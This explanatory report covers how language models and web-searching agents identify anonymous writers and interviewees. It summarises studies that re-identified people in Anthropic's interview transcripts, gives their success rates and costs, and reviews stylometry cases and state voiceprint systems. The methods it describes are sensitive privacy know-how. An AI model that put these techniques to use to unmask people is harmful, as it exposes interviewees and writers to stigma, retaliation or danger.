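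AI companies keep their models' training data secret, so Desai and colleagues inferred the role of exposure to a person's writing from indirect measures such as posting activity and the models' own ratings. They couldn't say how much text it takes to make a person recognisable, and writers can't look up whether a model was trained on their old posts. Deleting the posts won't affect models already trained on them, and having another model rewrite a new text lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

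### Anonymous peer review

In many fields, peer review hides authors' names as well as reviewers'. Hiding authors' names is supposed to keep reviewers from favouring famous researchers. Desai and colleagues' results mostly threaten reviewers' anonymity, while *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* concerns authors' anonymity.

Academics began discussing the consequences within days. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quoted Piper's view that anonymous peer review will not last, because few people are qualified to review any given paper and small habits of style can tell them apart. The test with the ICML list supports this argument, since an author who can guess ten likely reviewers has far fewer names to choose from than the 3,672 Fable had.

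At that stage, the evidence on unpublished reviews came only from the six volunteers, a limitation stated in the passage Weinberg quotes from the paper. With the ICML reviews, the evidence for machine learning no longer comes only from those volunteers. The results for journal reviews suggest that researchers in other fields are also at risk, though less so.

Weinberg doubts that many junior academics will start signing their reviews, since mostly senior people with secure jobs can safely do so. He also doubts that universities will want to rely on the self-restraint of curious authors. A commenter on the post was less worried about philosophy, where people often present and post drafts before submitting them, so reviewers can usually find out who wrote a paper if they want to. On this view, blind review already depends partly on reviewers choosing not to look. The argument applies less well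 to the anonymity of reviewers, who don't post drafts of their reviews.

Weinberg also asks whether journals might turn to AI reviewers, which have no identity to protect. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-generated reviews of quantitative social science papers were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Many human reviewers already seem to use AI to write their reviews. In Desai and colleagues' sample of recent journal reviews, the models could rarely name the reviewers when Pangram classified the reviews as AI-written, so using AI may have kept these reviewers anonymous.

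## Experiments that re-identify interviewees from anonymised transcripts

The models in Desai and colleagues' tests mostly named writers they had learned about in training. An agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as web search, can also look for people who were not in its training data. Interview transcripts contain many details it can search for, because interviewees answer follow-up questions.

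If the nurse said only that she had once worked in dialysis, thousands of people would fit. An interviewer would then ask how long she worked there, why she left and what she does now, and her answers could rule out most of them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the same point about chatbots in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. Someone who types "knee pain" into a search engine reveals very little, but if an assistant asks how the injury happened, they may also reveal when and where it happened and what they were doing.

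Re-identification means attaching a name to a record after someone has removed the names. Archivists call it jigsaw identification when it is done by combining details. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data*, which advises researchers who deposit interviews in a national archive, warns that removing names is rarely enough. Its examples of revealing details include a rare occupation in a small community, a distinctive career and a detailed timeline.

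### Typed answers and spoken ones

Most of the experiments use a dataset that Anthropic published on 4 December 2025. It contains 1,250 interviews about using AI at work: 1,000 with people from a general sample of occupations, 125 with scientists and 125 with creative professionals. According to Anthropic (2025), its chatbot Claude asked the questions on Claude's website, and each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The company recruited participants through crowdworking platforms and got their consent to release the transcripts. Anthropic redacted names and publication titles but left in descriptions of people's work.

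Participants typed their answers because the interviewing tool handled only text. A language model wrote the interviews in *AgentDoxx*, a later test. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that software can recognise speakers by their word choice. The tests on telephone calls and podcasts measured that ability.

Experiments on typed text mostly measure how much people reveal through the facts they mention. Those facts survive transcription, so the results should broadly apply to transcribed speech. Transcription software might garble the one technical term or place name that a search depends on, but an hour of conversation would usually reveal more than 15 minutes of typing.

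### The scientists' interviews

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with the scientists, whose interviews opened with a request to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. One model identified 24 of the 125 transcripts as mentioning a published work. An agent then searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in each candidate from "very low" to "very high".

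Seven transcripts received a "very high" rating. Li compared each with the publications and accepted six, in which the methods, results, timeline and team make-up all matched. The seventh interviewee seemed to describe a paper still under review. The agent had found earlier papers by much the same group, so this person may become identifiable once the new paper appears.

Finding a paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, who could be any of its co-authors. Some of the six had described a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author. In several cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough details to identify the project, though no single answer was enough.

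Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. At that price, someone could try all 1,250 transcripts for about $600.

Some scientists had admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might forbid. The wider dataset is also sensitive, as Anthropic reports that 69% of the general sample mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker told the interviewer they hid their methods from colleagues.

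The day after the release, Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Li points out that the interviewer had assured participants in the general sample that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Someone could reasonably agree to publication on those terms without expecting a stranger to work out their name.

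In February, Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers checked the 11 by hand and found that two transcripts contradicted what was publicly known about the person named. They counted the other nine as correct, which gives a precision of 82%. With only 11 names, the true figure could plausibly be between about 50% and 95%. Some of the nine could also be wrong, because a transcript may fit a co-author of the right person equally well.

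Ko and colleagues studied the same scientists separately and confirmed the identities of six. The team can't tell whether these are the six Li identified, because nobody has published the identities. In one case, their agent found a public academic profile that described the interviewee's research philosophy in almost the same words as the transcript. Wording that people reuse can therefore be as easy to search for as facts about them.

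The researchers could check whether one identification of this kind was correct. They gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, and it correctly named one person by combining clues from several conversations.

### Agents tested on people with known names

Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. As in their experiment with 89,000 candidates, they removed direct identifiers, but this time the agent had to find each person on the open web instead of choosing from a list.

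It named the right person for 226 of the 338 (67%) and the wrong one for 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost $1 to $4, more than Li's searches but far less than hiring an investigator.

Two smaller tests on Reddit users had less success:

| People sought | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
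| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics whose Reddit usernames contained their real names | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Software engineers who had posted their LinkedIn page for career advice | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |

Lermen and colleagues suggest that the engineers were harder to find because many wrote about software in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects. All three groups had made their names public, so the results probably overstate the risk to people who are hiding. Interviewees are somewhere between the two, because they expect the publisher to remove their names but have agreed to answer questions about themselves.

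### All 1,250 transcripts

Scientists are unusually easy to search for because they publish, so the results for them are a poor guide to the other 1,125 interviewees. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, searched for everyone in the dataset and counted 53 transcripts as re-identified. The 53 include cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Experts reviewed the matches, but no participant confirmed one.

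*AgentDoxx*, published in October 2026, reports a stricter count of the same transcripts. In a first run, the agent returned a high-confidence answer for 124 of them. For 60 of these, it had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and for another three it named a business. When the researchers ran the 60 again, the agent linked 11 to a person, bringing the total to 72.

The researchers then repeated the searches up to four times. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of the four runs, at least twice with high confidence. Of the 72 transcripts, 42 passed. One more match came from a version of the test in which the researchers asked only for public works that fitted the description, not for the interviewee's identity, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4% of the dataset.

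| Source | Transcripts in the set | Counted as re-identified | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 125 scientists | 6 (4.8%) | Publication matched, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 scientists | 9 (7.2%) | Person named, checked by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | 125 scientists | 6 (4.8%) | Person named, several clues confirmed |
| Li and colleagues | 1,250, all groups | 53 (4.2%) | Person or small group, reviewed by experts |
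| *AgentDoxx* | 1,250, all groups | 43 (3.4%) | Same person in at least three of four runs |

The rate was higher among scientists than in the other two groups, and only three of the 125 creative professionals passed. In the successful cases, the agent often based its searches on the opening exchange, in which interviewees described their job, institution and expertise.

Repeating a search removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake every time, such as always choosing the best-known researcher in a field. The count also leaves out people whom the agent missed but a better one would find. The 3.4% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and only the participants could confirm which.

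### Synthetic interviews with known answers

*AgentDoxx* uses 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities the researchers knew. The researchers started with people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum, where hosts usually say who they are and link to pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview for each person around eight questions modelled on Anthropic's. Models and human reviewers then checked the interviews and removed direct identifiers. They deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there.

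About half of the facts collected about each person appeared in the interview, either stated or implied. Thirty people tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged most interviews of both kinds to be real.

The researchers tested nine models in 15 configurations, with or without web search and at different levels of reasoning effort. Models with web search could search up to ten times per interview, and the researchers removed r/IAmA pages from the results. The five best configurations each named the right person for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without a provider's safeguards.

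Those five configurations took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average, so longer searches added little accuracy. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 38.9% with no reasoning to 48.1% at its highest setting. At least one configuration succeeded on 506 of the 822 interviews (62%), so someone who tried several models could identify more people than the best single model does.

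The 48% comes from slightly lenient scoring. A model could offer several names for one interview, and the researchers counted it as correct if any of them was right. They also accepted close spellings, using a similarity score loose enough to match "David Jackson" with "David Johnson". A few of the answers counted as correct may therefore name someone else with a similar name.

### What web search adds

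Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15% to 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, named 2.8%.

The researchers checked whether each person's name appeared first in a model's search query or in a search result. If it appeared first in a query, the model had already guessed the name and was checking it. If it appeared first in a result, the search had probably found the person. For Kimi K3, the name appeared first in a query in 22% of all interviews and first in a result in 19%. For the two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting, it appeared first in a result three to five times as often as in a query.

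Running Kimi K3 again without search supported this distinction. It still named 81% of the people whose names it had guessed before searching, but only 25% of those it had identified through search.

The main difficulty was finding a page that named the interviewee. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but even the most successful configuration found the name for only 53% of interviews. An interviewee's safety therefore depends largely on whether searching for details in the transcript leads to a page about them. When a model gave a wrong answer even though the right name had appeared in its results, it named a specific innocent person 82% of the time.

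### Filtering by confidence

Because the models offered several names per interview, most of their suggestions were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with search, between 18% and 45% of the names were right. Among the names that a model had marked "High" or "Very High" confidence, between 89% and 97% were right.

Search mostly increased how many people the models could name with confidence. Kimi K3 gave a high-confidence name for 39% of the interviews with search and 12% without it, and more than 93% of those names were correct in both cases. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, by contrast, became overconfident without search, and the share of its "Very High" confidence names that were correct fell from 99% to 55%.

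Precision would probably be lower in a real archive, where fewer people have a public profile. The agent linked 72 real transcripts to somebody, but only 42 of them passed the repeated searches.

### Why one figure is 3.4% and the other 48%

Most of the gap probably comes from who the subjects were. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the people in *AgentDoxx*, and all 822 had volunteered to answer questions from the public. Anthropic's general sample included a trucking dispatcher and an office assistant, whose jobs leave much less information online.

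The synthetic interviews were also easier to re-identify because their facts came from web pages about the subjects, so there was nearly always something online for an agent to match. A real interviewee may mention a project that no website describes. The two tests also used different agents and standards. The search of the real transcripts relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and required the same answer in at least three runs, whereas *AgentDoxx* reports the best of 15 configurations and accepted an answer with several names if one was right.

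The 48% is therefore a better guide to the risk for someone with a public profile, and the 3.4% is a better guide to the share of an ordinary group that an agent could identify in early 2026. Neither applies to everyone in a group. Averaged over all configurations, the models in *AgentDoxx* confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. One configuration named 61 of the 74 professors without a mistake. A professor's university, subject and publications are online and together identify one person, while actors share their credits with a whole cast.

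The nurse has no publications, but a local newspaper probably reported the ward's closure, and a cello teacher who wants pupils needs a web page. If that page mentions her years in nursing, an agent could find her. Otherwise, the link may exist only in her former colleagues' memories and the hospital's staff records.

An employer with personnel files and a short list of possible interviewees would probably identify many people whom an agent searching the open web would miss.

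### Research archives and oral histories

Researchers deposit interviews in archives so that others can reuse them, but the details that identify people are often the ones that make the interviews useful. The UK Data Service recommends replacing such details with descriptions instead of deleting them, for example using "a local company" for an employer's name, and warns against removing so much that the transcript loses its meaning. Tests on the *AgentDoxx* interviews confirm that removing names alone gives little protection against AI agents.

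Some archives limit who can read a transcript. In its training material, the UK Data Service (2025) distinguishes open, safeguarded and controlled data. The safeguarded level is for data where the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". Archivists who assessed this risk before web-searching agents existed may need to reassess it. Interviewees also become easier to identify over time, as they publish papers or appear in the news.

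*Patient and clinician perspectives on clinical trials in transplant failure* does not share its interview recordings, because the audio could easily identify people. It shares the anonymised transcripts only with approved researchers, because identification from those can't be ruled out either.

Researchers with approved access may use AI tools themselves. The Qualitative Data Repository, an archive at Syracuse University, sets rules for this in its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The policy forbids putting the archive's data into online tools that may keep it, and allows only offline models for the most sensitive interviews. Offline models keep the transcripts from leaking, but some can name interviewees even without web search. The policy makes researchers responsible for not reconstructing identities, but says the archive has little ability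 to monitor what they do.

A researcher could identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented ten-row tables, one anonymised and one not, with one person in both. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of the tests, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. Archived interviews are messier than these tables, but a researcher who asks an agent for background on an interviewee's workplace might also get the interviewee's name.

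The same tools could help archivists. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, a research review, suggests using AI for "intruder testing", in which an archive tries to identify its own interviewees before releasing anything. A successful attempt would show the archive which details to change, though a stronger model might identify people a year later in transcripts that passed the test. The review found little evidence so far on how AI will affect data sharing.

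Anthropic has since used its tool to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. Under its terms for sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may publish de-identified responses or share them with outside researchers and journalists, depending on each participant's choices. If 3.4% of the 81,000 were identifiable from their transcripts, that would be about 2,800 people.

The Oral History Association's *Principles and Best Practices Glossary* lets narrators use a pseudonym but says that oral historians can only rarely offer true anonymity. A life story told in order, with places, jobs and family events, contains far more clues than a short interview about AI at work. Many narrators don't want to be anonymous, and UCSB Library's training guide *Handling and Sharing Qualitative Data Responsibly and Effectively* notes that archives can share oral histories under the person's name. An agent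 can't expose narrators who are already named, but it might identify relatives or neighbours they describe without naming. A named recording could also help identify the narrator if they later spoke anonymously elsewhere.

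## Reported cases of people named by their writing or voice

Researchers who test a matching program usually know the correct match. But when a newspaper or police force names an anonymous author, that person may deny it, and the match then needs other evidence to support it, such as a confession or DNA.

### Cases that a confession or physical evidence settled

The bomber the FBI called the Unabomber killed three people between 1978 and 1995. In September 1995 newspapers printed his long manifesto against technology. David Kaczynski's wife already suspected David's brother Ted. After reading the manifesto, David searched the family papers and found letters from the 1970s in which Ted had made similar complaints in similar phrases.

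Commenters on *Show HN* (costco, 2022), which announced a tool for matching Hacker News users by writing style, quoted Wikipedia's account of what happened next. A former FBI profiler compared the manifesto with typed copies of Ted's letters and put the chance that the same person wrote both at better than 60%, and a second team put it higher. An FBI analyst then compared the manifesto with an essay Ted had written in 1971 and concluded that the author was almost certainly the same. The FBI combined this with facts about the bombings and Ted's life to get a search warrant. Agents found a finished bomb in his cabin in April 1996, and he later pleaded guilty.

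The 60% judgement was useful because David had already narrowed the pool to one man, using his memory of both Ted's opinions and his phrases. It would have helped little in a search of the whole country.

In 2013 someone told a *Sunday Times* journalist on Twitter that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith". The paper asked the computer scientist Patrick Juola to compare the book with novels by Rowling and three other British writers. Rowling's style was the closest match, and she confirmed that she was the author. Without the tip, she would probably not have been among the four candidates.

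In an older British case, detectives hunting the murderer known as the Yorkshire Ripper received a tape in 1979 from a man who said he was the killer. Dialect experts placed his accent in a small part of Sunderland, in north-east England. Detectives then discounted suspects with other accents, including the actual murderer, Peter Sutcliffe, who killed three more women before his arrest in 1981. The man on the tape was a hoaxer, John Humble. DNA from one of his envelopes led police to him in 2005, and he pleaded guilty.

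The experts were right about the accent, since Humble did come from Sunderland. But the detectives wrongly assumed that the man on the tape was the murderer, when even a perfect voice match can identify only the speaker.

### The QAnon posts

In 2022 *The New York Times* named two men as the likely writers of the "Q" posts that started the QAnon conspiracy movement. Part of its evidence came from Florian Cafiero, a French computational linguist, who with a colleague had compared the posts with the writing of thirteen people journalists already suspected. Both men denied being Q.

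Four years later, in the same newspaper, Carreyrou and Freedman (2026) wrote in *Who Is Satoshi Nakamoto?* that Cafiero had helped the newspaper identify the two people behind QAnon. They did not mention the denials. The comparison is still evidence, but it can only show which of the thirteen came closest.

### Bitcoin's inventor

The inventor of Bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and largely fell silent in April 2011. People have since proposed more than 100 candidates, at least 99% of whom must be wrong unless a group invented Bitcoin. Fortune (2026) reports that *Newsweek* named Dorian Nakamoto, a Californian man, in 2014, and that an HBO documentary named Peter Todd, a Canadian developer, in 2024. Todd later produced photographs of himself skiing or caving at times when Satoshi was posting online. An alibi like this can be much stronger evidence than a similarity in writing style.

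Carreyrou and Freedman named Adam Back, a British cryptographer, as Satoshi, which he denies. Back invented Hashcash, a system that deters spam by making computers solve small puzzles, and Satoshi adapted it for Bitcoin. The reporters assumed that Satoshi had posted under another name on one of three cryptography mailing lists. More than 34,000 users had posted on those lists before Bitcoin appeared. The reporters dropped users with fewer than ten posts, which left 1,615, and then those who had never discussed digital money, which left 620.

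| Comparison with Satoshi's writing | Candidates | Result for Back |
|---|---|---|
| Cafiero's stylometry on academic papers | 12 | First, barely ahead of Hal Finney, another cryptographer |
| The same papers, with style distance calculated differently | 12 | Behind other candidates |
| Shared words that have no synonyms | 620 | First, with 521; a few others were close |
| Shared hyphenation errors | 620 | First, with 67 of 325; the next person had 38 |

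Cafiero called both of his results inconclusive. The test of words without synonyms favours technical terms, so it mostly measures what people wrote about. Only the hyphenation test showed a clear gap between candidates. For that test, the reporters had an AI model list the places where Satoshi's hyphens broke the newspaper's style rules, then counted how many of those errors each candidate shared.

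The A.I. model only listed errors, though Back spoke of what "the A.I. said with the data". The reporters chose the candidates and the test. Carreyrou decided to count hyphens after noticing that Back and Satoshi misused them in similar ways. People who write more also have more chances to share an error, and the reporters give no count adjusted for how much each person wrote. They also don't describe testing the method on list members whose identities they knew, which would have shown how often the top scorer is the right person.

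They also looked for rare expressions. Before Satoshi did, only eight people on two of the lists had written "proof-of-work" with hyphens as a noun, and four had mentioned WebMoney, a Russian online currency that Satoshi once referred to. Back was the only person in both groups. If the groups were random draws from the 620 candidates, they would overlap about 5% of the time. But Back wrote about electronic money constantly, so he was more likely than most to be in each. Satoshi also cited Back's Hashcash paper and could have picked up some of his vocabulary and spelling from reading Back's work.

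The reporters then screened the 620 for other habits that Carreyrou had noticed in Satoshi's writing. They first removed 58 people who did not leave two spaces between sentences. However, Carreyrou had found these habits by reading Satoshi's texts alongside more than a thousand of Back's posts, so Back was certain to pass.

The same procedure could single out almost anyone. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of sharing any given habit with Satoshi. A reporter who picks a candidate at random and checks 20 habits will find about ten in common. If the habits are independent, on average fewer than one of the other 619 candidates will share all ten.

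The evidence beyond writing style is more interesting. In 1998 Back suggested using Hashcash to create coins for b-money, another cryptographer's proposal for electronic cash, and Satoshi later combined the same two ideas. Back had discussed electronic cash for years but did not comment publicly on Bitcoin until June 2011, six weeks after Satoshi fell silent. He told Carreyrou that he had been busy with work.

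The evidence against Back being Satoshi includes emails he produced in a London court case, which show Satoshi writing to him in August 2008. Carreyrou suspects that Back wrote both sides of the exchange, and Back ignored requests for the emails' metadata, which might have shown where they came from. Carreyrou also attributes the failure of stylometry to deliberate disguise. Satoshi may well have disguised his style, but this explanation weakens the case built on shared habits, because he would have had to defeat Cafiero's program while overlooking his use of hyphens.

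One piece of evidence came from a recorded interview. Carreyrou mentioned Satoshi's remark about being better with code than with words, and Back replied that he had done "a lot of yakking" on the mailing lists. Carreyrou took this as a slip in which Back spoke as Satoshi. Back said he was responding to a general point about technical people. Both readings fit the recorded words, and Carreyrou had already told Back that he believed him to be Satoshi.

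Quartz (2026) quotes Back's explanation that the rest is coincidence and "similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests". Schneier (2026) took no position in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* He found the article convincing but added that it was "written to be convincing". Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, thinks confirmation bias misled the reporter. He also cites the journalist Laura Shin, who thought Back's many interviews after the article were odd behaviour for Satoshi but less odd for a man promoting a new Bitcoin company.

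Satoshi could prove their identity by using a private key from one of Bitcoin's first blocks, but nobody can prove in the same way that they are not Satoshi. Wrongly naming someone could endanger as well as embarrass them, because thieves might act on an unproven claim to get Satoshi's coins, which were worth about $118 billion in May 2025. Roberts quotes the writer Om Malik's objection that Satoshi, unlike the Unabomber, was not hiding any wrongdoing.

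### A public search for second accounts

In November 2022, a programmer using the name costco released a website that listed the 20 Hacker News users whose writing most resembled that of any chosen user. The site compared how often people used common short sequences of words and characters. According to costco, it cost $8, for a day's server rental.

Hundreds of users tried the tool on themselves, so many could check its results. One reported that it found all of their roughly ten old accounts, along with many false positives. Another had four accounts, none of which scored above 50%, but a search for any one of them consistently ranked the other three second, third and fourth. This user began choosing words carefully to keep a fifth account separate.

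Other users had no second account and still got strong matches. The site showed some matches in bold, and one user with no other accounts got 19 bold names out of 20, all scoring above 0.6. A stranger can therefore score higher than a person's own account. Rank was more useful in the four-account example, but costco told one user that being listed is not by itself a sign of a second account, because the site lists 20 names for everybody.

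Suppose one user in ten has a second account and the site always lists it. Searching for 1,000 users would produce 20,000 names, and 100 of them (0.5%) would be right. The site could still help someone who already suspected that two particular accounts belonged to the same person, and costco first checked it this way.

Users also argued over whether one account belonged to a prominent member of the site. Some pointed to shared interests and phrases, and others replied that many people there imitate him. Less than a year later, *Linking Alt Accounts* (jefftk, 2023) listed the match among the tool's successes without mentioning the dispute, much as the contested QAnon match came to be repeated as fact.

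The blogger jefftk ran a similar search on two other forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, but kept the code and results private. Later the programmer antirez rebuilt the Hacker News search and published instructions for reproducing it. His small server could handle 80,000 similarity searches a second.

### Writers who tested chatbots on themselves

Writers who test a chatbot on their own unpublished work know who wrote it, so the correct answer is not in dispute. Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper from 125 words of a political column. When she tried texts less like her usual work, it also named her from a report on a pupil's schoolwork, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

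Piper ruled out some obvious leaks by using a private browsing mode, repeating the test through Anthropic's programming interface, and having a friend run it on his own computer. One reader found that his personal settings affected the result. Claude kept naming writers he had listed there, but once he deleted the list, it named Piper every time.

Another reader suggested that Claude might favour Piper because she is known for asking chatbots to guess authors. Testing this would require giving Claude many texts by other people and counting how often it named her. Piper accidentally ran a small version of this test when she entered a close friend's messages from a private chat group, and Claude named Piper and another member of the group. She concluded that friends pick up each other's habits, but a model biased towards her would make the same mistake. Either way, Claude's answer would have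 led someone investigating the friend to the right social circle but the wrong person.

Claude's explanations did not help distinguish these possibilities. Its explanation for one correct answer was that effective altruists, whose movement she has written about, famously love the film she was reviewing. She doubts that this is true. Such an explanation gives an employer no evidence beyond the guess itself.

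Other journalists repeated the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier. According to the extract in FlowingData, Claude identified her from even less of her mother's eulogy, although she had removed some biographical details. Semafor reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book was already public.

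Werd I/O's *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* describes Claude failing to identify the blogger from his fiction. Claude listed several well-known authors with similar writing habits, none as a confident match. The blogger thinks too little of his fiction is available for the model to recognise him. Abstaining was better for the listed authors than confidently naming one of them would have been.

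### Why published cases can't give a success rate

People are more likely to write about a chatbot that recognises them than about one that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 writers test whether a chatbot recognises them, and it recognises 50. If all 50 publish the result, but only 10 of the other 950 do, then 83% of the published accounts will describe a success, although the true success rate is 5%. The writers most likely to try the test and to find an audience also have the most writing in the training data.

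Investigations have the same problem, because police forces and newspapers have little reason to report inconclusive comparisons. Cafiero had already failed to identify Satoshi for an earlier book, and readers know about his later inconclusive results only because Carreyrou and Freedman chose to report them. Their article would have looked much stronger if it had left those results out and kept the hyphen count.

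Some successful identifications never become public either. A company that works out which engineer wrote a negative review has no reason to say so, and may give her a poor reference. She might never learn that anyone had compared her emails with the review.

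## Voice and text matching systems in use by governments and companies

Use of matching by governments and large companies is easier to trace than use by a single employer, because their purchases leave a record in contracts and some of their memos leak. Documents that show a system working on real people count as documented use. Those that show only a funded project, a pilot or a request to suppliers count as documented research or planning. If the only evidence is that an organization could use a technique, the claim that it does is an inference from capability.

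| System | What the public evidence supports | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence: recognising foreign targets by voice | Documented use | Memos up to 2012 |
| US intelligence: voiceprints of ordinary Americans | Inference | None |
| Chinese police: collecting voice samples | Documented use | 2017 |
| Chinese police: picking out voices in phone calls | Documented research (pilot) | 2017 |
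| US prisons: voiceprints of prisoners | Documented use | 2026 |
| US immigration detention: voiceprints of detainees and callers | Documented planning | November 2026 |
| British tax authority: voice as a password | Documented use | 2019 |
| Meeting assistants: labelling speakers | Documented use; plaintiffs allege stored voiceprints | 2026 |
| US intelligence: finding authors by style | Documented research | 2024 |
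| US immigration agency: tools that join up online accounts | Documented purchasing | 2026 |
| Anyone: recognising speakers from transcripts alone | Inference | None |

### Intercepted calls

In 1980 FBI agents recorded a man arranging to visit the Soviet embassy in Washington but could not identify him. He was Ronald Pelton, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. He sold secrets for another five years, until a defector's information exposed him. In a 2006 NSA memo published by The Intercept (2018), analysts described using software to match the old recordings of Pelton to one another, and argued that this technology could have caught him early. To identify him, though, the FBI would also have needed a known sample of his voice and a reason to include former NSA staff among the candidates.

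The memo is one of many that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. They show that the agency has used speaker recognition since at least 2003, without the knowledge of the people it recorded. Analysts made voiceprints of Osama bin Laden and other Al Qaeda leaders and checked whether recordings were really of Saddam Hussein. When Iran's president visited New York in 2007, analysts targeted the phones of as many of his 143 delegates as they could, and the software found the foreign minister's conversations. By 2010 the main system could process more than 25 foreign languages.

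Some uses spread beyond the original targets. In 2008 analysts at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, took a system they had set up for a network of Afghan drug traffickers and ran it on the traffic of a whole zip code to find more targets. According to the 2006 memo on Pelton, the NSA was applying voice matching to a programme for catching spies among its own staff. The memos don't record anyone caught this way. Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told The Intercept that the government could also use the technology to track journalists and unmask their sources.

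After analysts noticed targets disguising their voices, the agency built software to look for altered speech. The software scanned more than a million pieces of audio and found at least 80 examples from Yemen.

Timothy Edgar, a former White House adviser, pointed out that speaker recognition can also protect privacy, because it lets analysts skip strangers' calls. One memo praises it for confirming that a speaker is a Chinese leader "and not a guy from the doughnut shop". But the software can find a voice only in calls already collected, so it also gives agencies a reason to collect more.

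The memos don't show whether the NSA made voiceprints from ordinary Americans' conversations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny anything in them. The leaked material dates from 2012 or earlier. The NSA seems unlikely to have abandoned a technology it had spent a decade improving, but its present use is an inference.

### Police databases

Chinese police have been collecting voice samples for a national database, according to Human Rights Watch's *China voice biometric collection threatens privacy* (2017). The authorities were also working with iFlytek, which makes 80% of the country's speech recognition technology, on a pilot system to pick out targeted voices in phone calls. Time reported that the collection held tens of thousands of samples and that the matching system was thought to still be in development.

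Police in Xinjiang, home to 11 million Uyghurs, bought voice collection systems in 2016. Human Rights Watch (2017) cites a local police station that reported monthly quotas for collecting biometric data. Such quotas give officers little reason to let anyone refuse. The Intercept reported that the government aimed to link each voice to an identity number, ethnicity and home address, and that iFlytek had patented a way to find audio files for "monitoring public opinion".

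Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance normalization in China could spread, Brookings warns* describes bidding documents in which police in the city of Zhongshan later asked for cameras that could record voiceprints within a 300-foot radius. The request does not prove that the cameras worked or that anyone installed them. The purchases and the collection are well documented, but the evidence doesn't show automatic monitoring of phone calls beyond the pilot.

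European police have tested a similar system. In November 2017, more than 100 analysts, researchers and police officers from over 50 countries watched an EU-funded program identify unknown speakers from social media recordings and lawfully intercepted calls. Interpol announced the demonstration, which is evidence of research but not of routine use.

### Prisoners and the people they call

In 2018 a counsellor at New York's Sing Sing prison gave John Dukes a sheet of phrases to read into a telephone. If he refused, he would lose the right to make calls. He read them so he could speak to his family, and says nobody told him that the system was making a voiceprint. The Intercept (2019) found that New York had enrolled about 92% of its nearly 50,000 prisoners, and that prison databases across the United States held at least 200,000 voiceprints.

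Texas required a voiceprint from any state prisoner who wanted to use the phone. In Pinal County, Arizona, prisoners who refused to enrol could call only their lawyers, and the contract for Alachua County, Florida, provided for "covert" enrolment. Many people in county jails were awaiting trial, and in The Appeal's *Jails across the U.S. are extracting the voice prints of people*, Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown Law, called for jails to destroy the voiceprints of anyone who isn't convicted. New York and Texas keep released prisoners' voiceprints.

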